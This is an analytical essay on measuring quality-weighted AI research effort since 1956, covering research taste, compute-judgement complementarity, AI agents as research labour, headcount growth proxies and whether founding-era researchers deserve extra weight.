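Here $n_i$ later papers cite only the paper in question, $n_j$ cite both it and at least one of its references, and $n_k$ cite only its references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas, and the difference was larger among high-impact work. Topic and research design explained little of the difference. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it did not arise simply because more original scientists prefer small teams.

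The index has a flaw that matters for this comparison: adding references to a paper can lower its $D$ even if the research is identical. Suppose 60 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 20 cite the paper and one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. $D$ is then 0.4. If the paper had also cited a few well-known works, 20 of the 60 might cite one of those works too, and another 100 papers might cite only the references. $D$ would then be zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli have criticised the index for this reason, and argue that its relationship with team size looks different after adjusting for longer reference lists.

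The transformer paper fits the original finding, since eight authors proposed a design that much larger teams then developed. One famous example proves little, but it shows that a small group's idea can affect the work of thousands of people.

### When computing power is scarce

Researchers at an AI company usually have more ideas than they can test. Suppose 5% of a company's ideas would work, and it can run 100 experiments a year. Choosing ideas at random would give about five successes. If a researcher with good judgement picks ideas that work 20% of the time, the same number of experiments would give about 20.

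| Ideas | Experiments | Successes, random choice | Successes, good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 |

Hiring enough people to double the number of ideas achieves nothing here, because the company can't run more experiments. Doubling the computing power raises the benefit of good judgement from 15 extra successes to 30. Computing power and judgement are therefore complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

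The example understates the value of extra staff. A larger pool of ideas gives a good judge better ones to choose from, and engineers can make each experiment cheaper. In every row, the good judge gets four times as many successes as random choice. More computing power increases the number of successes that depend on good judgment, but it doesn't improve the person's judgment.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published that December, puts the same idea into a forecast. The forecast concerns when AI will automate coding and then AI research. A reader who had discussed the model with members of the team posted a summary of its equations, which simplify to

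$$R=T\,X,\qquad X=\left(\alpha\,C^{0.65\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,L^{0.5\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$R$ is research effort, $T$ is how well the company chooses experiments, $X$ is the rate at which it completes them, $C$ is the computing power available for experiments, and $L$ is the amount of coding labour. The constant $\alpha$ determines how much computing power counts relative to labour. $X$ is a weighted power mean with $\rho = -0.155$, which makes labour and computing power mild complements. The exponent on labour, $\lambda = 0.5$, allows for duplicated work.

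If $C$ and $L$ both start at 1 and $\alpha$ is a half (a value chosen here for simplicity), doubling coding labour raises research effort by 19%, and doubling computing power raises it by 25%. Doubling the quality of choice doubles research effort, while even a tenfold rise in coding labour adds only 73%.

### Research taste

People in AI call $T$ research taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, defines it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions". The AI Futures Model's definition is narrower and more useful for a forecast, because it measures how much value a researcher gets from each experiment they select.

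According to the reader's summary, taste follows a lognormal distribution, with a value of 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for the researcher at the 99.9th percentile. These two values determine the whole distribution, so the 90–10 ratio is about 3.0, the top 1% of researchers have a taste of at least 2.7, and the top 10% have about 20% of the total. The 90–10 ratio is close to the 3.2 for Sinatra and colleagues' *Q*, and is at the bottom of the range of 3 to 11 that seemed defensible for differences between people.

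The two figures measure different things, and the one for taste has a weak basis, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The modellers describe many of their parameter values as intuitive guesses. In a reply to the summary, one of them cited a survey with twelve responses, to be taken "with a huge grain of salt". The survey suggested that each standard deviation improves taste by about the same proportion near the top as in the middle, as a lognormal distribution requires. The gap of 3.7 therefore seems to rest on opinion rather than on records of whose experiments worked.

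### One chooser or a thousand?

The model calculates a company's overall taste by averaging the taste of all its researchers. This is the adding rule again, and it means that any one researcher has little effect. In a company of 1,000, the best researcher would typically have a taste of about 3.9, and replacing them with a median researcher would reduce the average by only 0.3%.

The same reader objected that the best researchers must add more than this because they can set research directions. The modeller replied that the team had wanted to replace the average with something else but had not yet done so. If the best researcher chose all the experiments, replacing that person with a median researcher would reduce research effort by about 75%.

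A company would give the job to its second-best researcher, though, not a median one. In a group of 1,000, that person would typically have a taste of about 3.5, so the loss would be 12%. This marginal loss, which earlier seemed the right basis for a weight, still equals the average contribution of 120 employees. A person with only four times the taste of a typical colleague could therefore deserve a weight above 100 purely because of their position.

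The survey behind the 2025 forecast hints at which rule researchers believe. On one reading, respondents thought a company would progress about 2.5 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best, and a company of only median researchers would speed up 6.25 times from the same change. The second figure looks like an assumption about the median company rather than a separate answer, because it is exactly the square of 2.5. If it is a separate answer, the real company would be 2.5 times as productive as the median one, whereas averaging the lognormal curve gives only 1.09. Respondents would then seem to believe that leading researchers already contribute much more than their share of the headcount.

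Both calculations also assume that a company can tell who has the best taste. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested something close to this with TASTE, a benchmark for judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Pairs of researchers discussed the proposals and decided the right answers. Other researchers' scores matched those answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was 83% in the 50 of 92 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals.

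So taste is not purely a matter of opinion. However, *TASTE* acknowledges that each answer came from two people who had worked for less than an hour, and that their agreement was around chance when their confidence was medium or weak. Agreement also doesn't show that they chose the better proposals, because nobody carried out all the proposals to see which did best. If a proposal looked strange to most experts but turned out to be right, a measure of agreement would count against the one person who saw its value.

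### The case for interchangeable researchers

Staged testing is a good reason to think that individual judgement matters less than it used to. If a company can try a hundred ideas at a tiny scale, a poor idea wastes little compute, and somebody with mediocre taste can find a good one by elimination. Companies can also copy each other's published methods, and several often release comparable models within months of each other. A researcher who has a breakthrough at one company may be only slightly ahead of somebody at another.

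Technological trends are also very regular. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Model describes a 2013 study in which Nagy and colleagues compared 62 technologies. Two simple rules, one based on cumulative production and the other on time, predicted costs almost equally well, and neither included anything about the people involved. If brilliant individuals mattered much, we might expect the trends to jump whenever such a person arrived.

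This last argument is weaker than it seems, because a field with the same mix of talent from year to year can progress smoothly however unequal its members are. An insurer's yearly payments can likewise be steady even if a few claims make up most of the cost. A smooth trend is evidence against large changes in the mix, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if the best tenth of researchers had never joined.

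Staged testing also has a limit, because a company makes few very large training runs and can't try each one out at full size beforehand. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the person who decides what to include has to guess, and more money now depends on that guess. As a very rough sign of this, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts the valuation of leading AI companies at $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. Its median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030. However, a valuation reflects the profits investors hope for and doesn't measure how many employees have a say in research.

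Taste may also depend partly on where a researcher works. Another commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it goes out of date as the field changes. If so, someone whose employer can afford thousands of experiments will develop better taste than an equally gifted person at a university. This would be a new form of cumulative advantage, so the researcher's weight should not include the whole difference in taste.

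Individuals have probably become easier to replace in most jobs at AI companies but harder to replace in a few. An engineer on a team of hundreds is easier to replace than one of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper. A research director's decision, however, now affects far more people and chips than it would have in 2017.

This affects the level of quality-weighted effort more than its growth. If the best people keep choosing the experiments, weaker recruits do not lower the quality of those choices. Each additional recruit adds less because the work is crowded or computing power is short, an effect λ already covers. The selection effect, and a *b* below 1, matter most where contributions add up or where one person's mistake can spoil everyone's work.

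### AI agents as research labour

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some of this work, but headcounts don't include them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work.

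If staff did the other 74% of the work as before and Claude's share was additional, the company did about 35% more work than its staff would have done alone. At the 11.4% annual growth rate Davidson used for AI, headcount would grow by less than 6% in six months. By this estimate, the increase from AI agents over six months was several times the increase from new staff.

But 35% is only a rough estimate. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what, and it has an interest in showing that they are capable. Claude may also have led a quarter of the work but produced less than a quarter of the results, if it took over routine projects or tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. Supervision takes time too, which would make the true gain smaller. But the figure leaves out any help Claude gave with work that people led, which would make the gain larger.

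Code gives the clearest illustration of why more labour need not mean proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describe an essay the company published in June 2026. Even the headlines disagree on the share. Both articles report that the company's bottleneck has moved to the people who review the code, an instance of Amdahl's law. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

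$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If writing code takes half of researchers' time and becomes 100 times as fast, their work as a whole gets only about twice as fast. The rest of the work then takes up nearly all their time, and much of it is deciding what to try and whether to trust the results.

Counting AI agents as researchers could be badly misleading. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a "superhuman coder", a company could run 30 agents for every human researcher, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Every researcher-year would then come with the equivalent of 900 years of a top coder's work. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI software would progress only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. A useful headcount would therefore have to include the agents' work, but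 count it as far less than 900 extra researchers per human.

AI agents also differ from people in how their ability is distributed. A thousand copies of one model have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so none of them stands out as a star. Their average ability can rise as soon as the company replaces the model, whereas the average ability of a field of human researchers changes over decades. The number of copies depends on how much computing power the company gives them, and they may have to share it with the experiments.

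For now, people seem to be better at choosing what to work on. Models did worse on TASTE than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals, even though the models could think at length before answering. If this continues, cheap agents will make good human judgement more valuable, because each person who has it can direct more work. In one scenario in Anthropic's essay, as The Decoder recounts it, people still set the direction, and companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The AI Futures Model instead assumes that AIs eventually replace every researcher whose taste they surpass, starting with the weakest. A company's average taste then rises slowly at first and faster once most researchers rely on the AIs' judgement, and human headcount stops mattering.

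A better measure would record effort by task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of the tasks in AI research, such as writing experiment code and deciding what experiment to run next, modelled on the American government's database of occupations. Companies could use the list to report how much people and AI agents each contribute, and where people remain the bottleneck. Measuring effort this way would change nothing for most of the period since 1956, because people did practically all the research. A count of researchers leaves out a substantial part of the labour only in the last few years of the series, when headcount has also grown fast.

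## How much does quality-weighting change the estimate of AI research since 1956?

An estimate of past effort can start from the number of AI researchers, but nobody has counted them year by year since 1956. Davidson therefore gathered indirect estimates of how fast their number had grown:

| What is counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% |
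| Researchers, according to the Chinese company Tencent | 10 in 1956 (assumed) to 200,000 in 2017 | 17% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences | 10 in 1956 (assumed) to 22,400 in 2018 | 13% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers (AI Index) | 1998–2018 | 11.4% |
| All AI publications (OECD) | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| All AI publications (OECD) | Last ten years of that period | 3% |

He also cites an unpublished article in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12%.

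Attendance is the weakest of these proxies, because recruiters and curious outsiders also go to conferences when a field becomes fashionable. The AI Index (2019) projected that 13,500 people would attend NeurIPS that year, 41% more than in 2018, while attendance at some other large AI conferences was growing by about 30% a year.

The count of conference authors comes from Element AI (2019), a Canadian company that covered 21 leading conferences. VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing, but there's still a shortage* (2019) reports that the 22,400 authors in 2018 were 19% more than in 2017 and 36% more than in 2015. The rise since 2015 is equivalent to 10.8% a year. This is the only growth rate here based on counts that define researchers the same way in each year, though it covers just three years. The 13% in the table, like Tencent's 17%, depends on Davidson's assumption that AI had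 10 researchers in 1956.

VentureBeat also cites LinkedIn data showing that the number of members who described themselves as AI professionals rose from 22,000 to more than 36,000 in one year. Many of the additional people were presumably doing the same job under a new title.

### The 11% from papers

Davidson's preferred figure comes from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), which counted AI articles, reviews and conference papers in Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature. The number of papers is a fair proxy for the number of authors, at least in recent data. Based on Li and colleagues' arXiv figures, the yearly number of AI papers grew by about 33% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and the number of authors by about 34%. If the same relationship held earlier, 11.4% growth in papers would mean about 11.7% growth in authors.

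The 11.4% is less certain. *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) reports that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by "more than 300%" between 1998 and 2018. A rise of 300% is a fourfold increase, or 7.2% a year, whereas 11.4% a year for twenty years would be almost a ninefold increase. "More than 300%" is consistent with both rates, but it would be an odd way to describe a rise of nearly 770%.

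Part of the gap may come from how the average was calculated. If papers rise by 50% one year and fall by 20% the next, the average of the two rates is 15%, but the number of papers has grown by only 9.5% a year. This would explain the whole gap only if yearly growth varied by about 30 percentage points around its average. The true rate could therefore be well below 11%.

### Newer counts

More recent data widen the range instead of narrowing it. Li and colleagues' figures imply these growth rates for authors:

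- about 34% a year for AI papers on arXiv, between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025
- about 50% a year for submissions to the conference ICLR, between 2017 and 2025
- about 7% a year for formal publications in all of computer science, between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023

The first two growth rates are almost certainly too high for the number of AI researchers. ICLR was a young conference in 2017 and has since become one of the most prestigious. The arXiv figure partly reflects the wider use of preprints, since the share of formally publishing computer scientists with a linked arXiv preprint rose by 25 percentage points between 2010 and 2023. The 7% rate avoids this problem, but it is probably too low for AI, which has grown faster than the rest of computer science.

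Davidson's 11% is therefore still a reasonable central figure for the whole period, though growth has probably been faster than that in recent years.

### An illustrative series

Suppose AI had 10 researchers at the start of 1956 and their number grew by 11% a year. By the start of 2020 there would be about 8,000, and the field would have accumulated about 76,000 researcher-years.

This series is meant to show how the weights affect the estimate, not to count every researcher. For 2018 it has about 6,500 researchers, while Element AI found 22,400 authors at 21 conferences alone. On arXiv, 569,869 people wrote 542,584 AI papers between 2010 and 2025. If they averaged half a paper a year after dividing credit among co-authors, as computer scientists on arXiv did, those papers represent about 1.1 million author-years, or about eight times the series' total for 1956 to 2025. Many of these authors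 spent only part of a year on research, but the series is probably still much too low.

Let an average researcher in 1956 have a weight of 1. If quality-weighted effort grows as headcount to the power *b*, the effort in year $t$ after 1956 is $10\times1.11^{\,bt}$, and the total after $T$ years is

$$E(T)=\frac{10\left(1.11^{\,bT}-1\right)}{b\ln 1.11}$$

The table compares three values of *b*. When *b* is 1, the average weight stays constant. A *b* of 0.7 is the bottom of the range that seemed reasonable given the evidence on recruits' ability. A *b* of 0.5 is the square-root rule, which has little support and serves as an extreme case.

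| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of effort | 11% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Total by 2020, in years of a 1956 researcher | 76,000 | 14,500 | 5,200 |
| Total by 2020, in years of a 2020 researcher | 76,000 | 108,000 | 147,000 |
| Share of the total from the first twenty years | 0.9% | 3% | 7% |
| Share of the total from the last ten years | 65% | 52% | 42% |
| Growth of the total from 2020 to 2036 | 5.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.4-fold |

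Whether weighting raises or lowers the total depends on the unit. With a *b* of 0.7, a researcher in 1956 was worth 7.4 researchers in 2020. The weighted total is therefore much smaller than the unweighted one if the unit is a year of work by a 1956 researcher, and larger if it is a year of work by a 2020 researcher. Both totals describe the same history, so a claim that AI has "really" had only 14,500 researcher-years of effort would mean little without its unit.

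The last three rows don't depend on the unit. Weighting increases the early decades' share of past effort, but that share stays small. Even with a *b* of 0.5, the first twenty years account for only 7%. Weighting also makes future growth smaller relative to what the field has already done, which matters more to a forecast based on proportional increases.

### Constant and drifting weights

However unequal researchers are, an average weight that stays the same cancels out of these relative figures. If $L_t$ is the headcount in year $t$ and the average weight is always $w$, then

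$$\frac{E_{2036}}{E_{2020}}=\frac{w\sum_{t\le 2036}L_t}{w\sum_{t\le 2020}L_t}=\frac{\sum_{t\le 2036}L_t}{\sum_{t\le 2020}L_t}$$

If the average weight changes over time, the growth rate of effort is roughly the growth rate of headcount plus that of the average weight. When headcount grows by 11% a year, the average weight has to fall by 3.1% a year for *b* to be 0.7, and by 5.1% a year for *b* to be 0.5. In the second case, the average researcher in 2020 would have less than 4% of the weight of the average researcher in 1956. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate for American researchers amounts to a fall of about 1.2% a year, which on its own would give AI a *b* of about 0.88.

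It also matters when the average weight falls. The cases below use the same headcounts and the same 3.1% annual fall, but at different times:

| When the average weight falls | Growth of total effort, 2020 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| Never | 5.3-fold |
| Only from 1956 to 2000 | 5.1-fold |
| Only after 2020 | 4.2-fold |
| Throughout | 3.2-fold |

A decline in the ability of new researchers that ended in 2000 hardly affects growth after 2020, because most of the total comes from researchers who worked after that decline. Even if the pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s were far more able than their successors, that alone would be a poor reason to expect slower growth today. A forecaster needs to know whether recruits have been getting weaker recently and whether they will continue to.

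### Errors in the headcount

Both the starting number of AI researchers and the definition of one are uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten. Including early work on machine translation and models of the brain might well raise the 1956 count from ten to a hundred. For 2017 and 2018, Tencent's estimate of the number of AI researchers is about nine times Element AI's.

The table shows how such errors affect the series, assuming each growth rate continues until 2036. Totals for the weighted series are in years of work by a 1956 researcher.

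| | Annual growth | Total by 2020 | Growth of the total, 2020 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 11% | 76,000 | 5.3-fold |
| Ten times as many researchers in every year | 11% | 760,000 | 5.3-fold |
| Ten times as many in 1956, same number in 2020 | 7.1% | 115,000 | 3.0-fold |
| Same number in 1956, ten times as many in 2020 | 15% | 567,000 | 9.4-fold |
| Original series, *b* = 0.7 | 7.6% | 14,500 | 3.2-fold |
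| Original series, *b* = 0.5 | 5.4% | 5,200 | 2.4-fold |

A tenfold error in every year acts like a constant weight, so it changes only the total. The same error at only one end of the period changes the growth rate by about four percentage points, slightly more than a *b* of 0.7 does. The two readings of the AI Index's figure, 11.4% and 7.2%, also differ by about this much.

Varying the growth rate across the full range of estimates changes the result far more than weighting does. If headcount grew by 3% a year, total effort would grow 1.7-fold between 2020 and 2036, and at 21% it would grow 21-fold. Faster recent growth alone can offset much of the effect of weighting. The number of computer science authors on arXiv grew by about 19% a year between 2021 and 2025. If the number of AI researchers grew that fast from 2020 to 2025 and by 11% a year afterwards, total effort would grow 7-fold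 by 2036 instead of 5.3-fold.

Better headcounts would therefore improve the estimate more than better weights would. The weights are still worth including because a *b* below 1 always lowers estimated growth, whereas errors in the headcount could push it either way.

The weights also depend on whom the headcount includes. Counting only some people as AI researchers gives them a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. A broad definition such as Tencent's includes many people on the edge of the field. If their share has grown over time, headcount has grown quickly while the average weight has fallen. A narrow definition, such as authors at leading conferences, excludes most of these people, so it needs less correction. If headcount under the broad definition grew by 17% a year, a *b* of 0.7 would reduce the growth of effort to 11.6%, close to the 11% that Davidson used without weighting.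 Applying the same *b* to a narrow count could correct twice for the same weak recruits.

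## Should the first decades of AI research count for more per researcher-year?

With a weighting exponent below 1, the average researcher's weight falls gradually as the field of AI grows. A forecaster could instead give extra weight only to the founding decades, when a few exceptional people produced ideas the field still uses. For example, a researcher-year between 1956 and 1976 might count as ten later ones. Whether this is reasonable depends on why those decades were productive. The researchers may have been unusually able, or the problems unusually easy.

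### The summer of 1956

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to bring ten people together for two months. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer.

The participants included Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design the IBM 701, an early large computer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that a chronology in *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) lists as the first AI program. Ray Solomonoff, who was also there, made a list of participants that has 20 entries. Four of the 20 (Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Newell and Simon) later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and two (Simon and the mathematician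 John Nash) won the Nobel prize in economics.

No random sample of today's AI researchers would have a record like that. But the organisers chose whom to invite, so the group doesn't represent everyone who worked on AI before 1976. Prizes were also easier to win because computer science had few candidates. The four shared three of the first ten Turing Awards. The award is still annual but there are now many more candidates, so a researcher's chance of winning is far lower, regardless of any change in ability.

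The workshop itself involved less than one researcher-year of work. According to Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, only Ray Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for all eight weeks. Another participant, Trenchard More, took attendance for two weeks, and on most days four or five people came. At that rate, eight weeks comes to 32 to 40 person-weeks of work.

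Many of the founders also divided their time between fields. Shannon worked on information theory and switching circuits, Rochester managed research at IBM, and McCarthy had worked on differential equations. The ten researchers Davidson assumes for 1956 may therefore amount to far fewer than ten full-time equivalents. If they spent half their time on AI, the weight per person should be lower, but their output per researcher-year was twice what the headcount suggests. It is simpler to correct the hours and use the weight only for ability.

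### Ideas that lasted

The founding decades produced several ideas that are still important in AI, though many of them had to wait:

| Idea | Early work | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | McCulloch and Pitts's mathematical model (1943), Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) | Interest fell after Minsky and Papert analysed the perceptron's limits (1969), then revived in the 1980s |
| Search through possible solutions | The Logic Theorist (1956) | In use ever since |
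| Reinforcement learning | Turing's proposal (1950), Samuel's checkers program (late 1950s) | Little progress until Barto and Sutton's work in the early 1980s |
| Algorithmic probability | Ray Solomonoff (1960) | Decades in which few AI researchers used probability |
| Backpropagation, a way of training neural networks | Linnainmaa (1970), Werbos (1974) | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it popular (1986) |

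Extra weight for 1956–1976 would not apply to all of this work. McCulloch and Pitts published their model before the count of researcher-years begins, and Turing also published his work before then. Barto and Sutton did their work after 1976.

The long gaps also weaken the case for extra weight. A researcher's weight should depend on how much later the field would have reached the same point without them. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, writes that observations from psychology motivated Barto and Sutton, who then built on existing mathematics of decision-making. They might have done much the same without Samuel's program. Backpropagation is a clearer case because several people discovered it independently. Without Werbos's 1974 thesis, the field would probably not have waited much longer for the method. By contrast, Grace Solomonoff argues in *Ray Solomonoff and The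 New Probability* (2026) that algorithmic probability led to better ways of handling data in machine learning. There is no obvious candidate in AI who would have discovered it at the same time without him.

People also tend to remember the successes. At Dartmouth, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical machine that rewired itself until it became stable. It kept no memory of earlier solutions, and the time it needed grew exponentially with its size. Hardly anyone works on homeostats now, but the years people spent on them belong in the total. Ray Solomonoff's list of participants includes an unnamed person identified only as another participant's friend. If we judge the period by McCarthy and Minsky, we count such people's time but leave them out of the average.

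Scarce computing power held back even good ideas. The world had a few hundred computers in 1956, according to Judith Hertog in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*. McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs, not the machines' capacity. This turned out to be badly wrong for neural networks. An early researcher may therefore have achieved less in a year than an equally able one could today. This doesn't justify giving early researcher-years a lower weight in a forecast that already counts computing power separately, as one version of Davidson's does.

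### The advantage of being first

The first papers in a field can collect many citations simply because they came first, so citations may not offer a more objective comparison between cohorts. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, studied 2,407 papers on the theory of networks from the field's first ten years. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each, and the next tenth averaged 26.

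Newman compared these figures with a model in which authors are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. The quality of a paper plays no role. If a fraction $t$ of the field's papers came out before a given paper, its expected number of citations is

$$\gamma(t)=r\left(t^{-1/(\alpha-1)}-1\right)$$

where $r$ and $\alpha$ are constants that Newman estimated from the overall distribution of citations, at 6.38 and 2.28. A paper that appears a tenth of the way through should have about 32 citations, and one that appears halfway through should have fewer than five. The real averages followed this curve closely.

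The founding paper can have an even larger lead. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) found that the founding paper of research on scale-free networks had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among later papers would predict. Herbert Simon's model predicts a factor of about 9.5. Being first could therefore make a founder look about ten times as important as a successor of equal ability.

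It is uncertain how well this applies to AI. Newman found no such advantage in research on adult neural stem cells, probably because that field was a branch of an established one, and AI also grew out of older subjects. Some papers also receive many more citations than their publication date predicts, so content matters too.

As a correction, Newman suggests comparing each paper with others from about the same time. By this measure, a 2006 paper with 63 citations stood out slightly more than an early one with 2,623, and the best papers were spread roughly evenly over the decade. The correction would help find outstanding people within a cohort of AI researchers. But it can't show whether the founding cohort was more able as a whole, because comparing each paper only with its contemporaries removes any difference between cohorts.

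### Able researchers or easy problems?

Suppose we could establish that early researchers really did achieve more per year. In the growth model that Davidson uses, there are two ways to explain this. Adding an average weight $w$ to the model and dividing by the number of researchers gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{L_A}=\delta\,w\,A^{\phi}$$

The left side is progress per researcher. It can fall because researchers' average weight $w$ falls, or because $\phi$ is negative and the level of technology $A$ has risen, which makes further progress harder.

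Imagine that progress per researcher falls tenfold while $A$ rises from 1 to 10. The table sets the later researchers' weight and $\delta$ at 1:

| Assumption | Progress per researcher, early | Progress per researcher, late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems only (φ = −1, early weight 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Abler pioneers only (φ = 0, early weight 10) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Some of each (φ = −0.5, early weight 3.2) | 3.2 | 0.32 | 10 |
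| Both in full (φ = −1, early weight 10) | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

The first three rows fit the observed tenfold fall. The last row counts that fall twice, which implies that early researchers achieved a hundred times as much as later ones. A forecaster makes this mistake by estimating $\phi$ from unweighted headcounts, which attributes the whole decline to $\phi$, and then giving early researchers extra weight because they achieved so much. Anyone who adds the weight has to re-estimate $\phi$, as Ekerdt and Wu did after correcting for falling ability.

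Giving early researchers extra credit because later work builds on their ideas causes a similar problem. In the model, their ideas raise $A$, and if $\phi$ is positive, a higher $A$ makes later research more productive, so the benefit already appears in later progress.

Early researcher-years count for more in Davidson's method even without any weights. Each trial is a 1% rise in cumulative effort, so a researcher-year contributes more to a trial when the total is small. In the illustrative series, 1956 has at least as many trials as 2020, with about one eight-hundredth of the researchers. The method therefore already reflects the view that the first discoveries were easier to make.

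In one calculation, which started in 5000 BC, Davidson weighted each year by the world's population, economic growth or technological progress, with an average weight of 1 for 1956 to 2020. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then amounted to only 139 to 220 trials. Population measures how many people could contribute. Weighting by progress is reasonable for calendar years, but it would not work for researcher-years in the growth model, because the model is supposed to explain progress.

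A fair test of ability would be to estimate how much an average researcher of 2020 would have achieved in 1956, with the education and computers of that time. If they would have achieved as much as the pioneers did, the right weight for the pioneers is 1, however important the pioneers' discoveries were.

### The burden of knowledge

Part of the pioneers' advantage was that they had less to learn. Participants at Dartmouth once had to look up "heuristic" in the dictionary. AI had so little prior work that a good mathematician could reach the frontier quickly.

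The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, studied how this changes as a field matures. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth model Davidson uses.) As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have to study for longer, specialise more narrowly, or both. Jones looked for these effects in American patents from 1975 to 1999:

- The average age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
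- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch to another field between patents.

Teams were also larger and inventors more specialised in fields with more accumulated knowledge, but the age at first invention was about the same in every field. Jones's explanation is that fewer people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying much longer.

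The figures on age are the least certain, since Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample. But Nobel laureates show a similar trend. *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership* reports that laureates' average age when they did their prize-winning research rose by about ten years during the 20th century.

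Longer training reduces the number of researcher-years each person supplies, not the value of each year. If the trend toward later starts seen in patents had applied to AI from 1956 to 2020, researchers would have been about four years older when they started by the end of that period. They would have lost about 12% of a 35-year career, but a count of active researchers already excludes those years.

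Narrower expertise is a poor reason to give early researcher-years extra weight, even though it makes each year of a researcher's work less productive on its own. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows economic growth much as a shrinking supply of easy discoveries does. He suggests that this burden may be why ideas seem harder to find, or may be an additional effect. Either way, a $\phi$ estimated from headcounts and progress includes it. The pioneers would have been more productive per year than equally gifted people today, but the model already allows for that.

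### Comparing discoveries across decades

A more direct way to compare cohorts is to ask scientists which discoveries were more important. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen put this question to physicists, chemists and life scientists, showing them pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields. They then calculated how often a discovery from one decade would be judged more important than one from another.

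New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* reports that physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new, and rated later decades lower. This fits the idea that the founding years of a subject are special. But in chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century did better than those from the first half, with no clear trend after 1950.

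New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter on the economics of innovation, argues that even a flat trend is a bad sign, because far more scientists were working in 1980 than in 1950 and the best discovery of the later period should therefore have been better. This is true, but the expected improvement is small. Under the lognormal curve fitted to Brazilian researchers, a fourfold increase in the number of researchers makes the best one only about a third better, a difference that a survey that compares pairs might easily miss.

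The survey ended with discoveries from the 1980s because, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by then, too few to judge. Collison and Nielsen found the shortage itself suggestive, but it might also mean that the Nobel committees were working through a backlog. Until the 1970s, about 90% of prize-winning papers had been published within the twenty years before the prize, compared with about half by 2015.

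Citation evidence has similar weaknesses. A study by Chu and Evans, described in New Things Under the Sun, found that a paper is less likely ever to reach the most-cited 0.1% if its field publishes more papers. This may be because new discoveries are smaller, or because large fields keep citing the same classics out of habit. If habit is the reason, the founders of AI will seem more and more exceptional as the field grows.

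Researchers also disagree about whether papers have become less disruptive, meaning less likely to be cited in place of earlier work. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible disruptiveness score once it is cited, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references too. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) found that removing papers with that score, most of which had no recorded references, almost eliminated the decline. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replied that the critics' own corrected models still show a statistically significant decline. But with millions of papers, even a tiny decline can be statistically significant.

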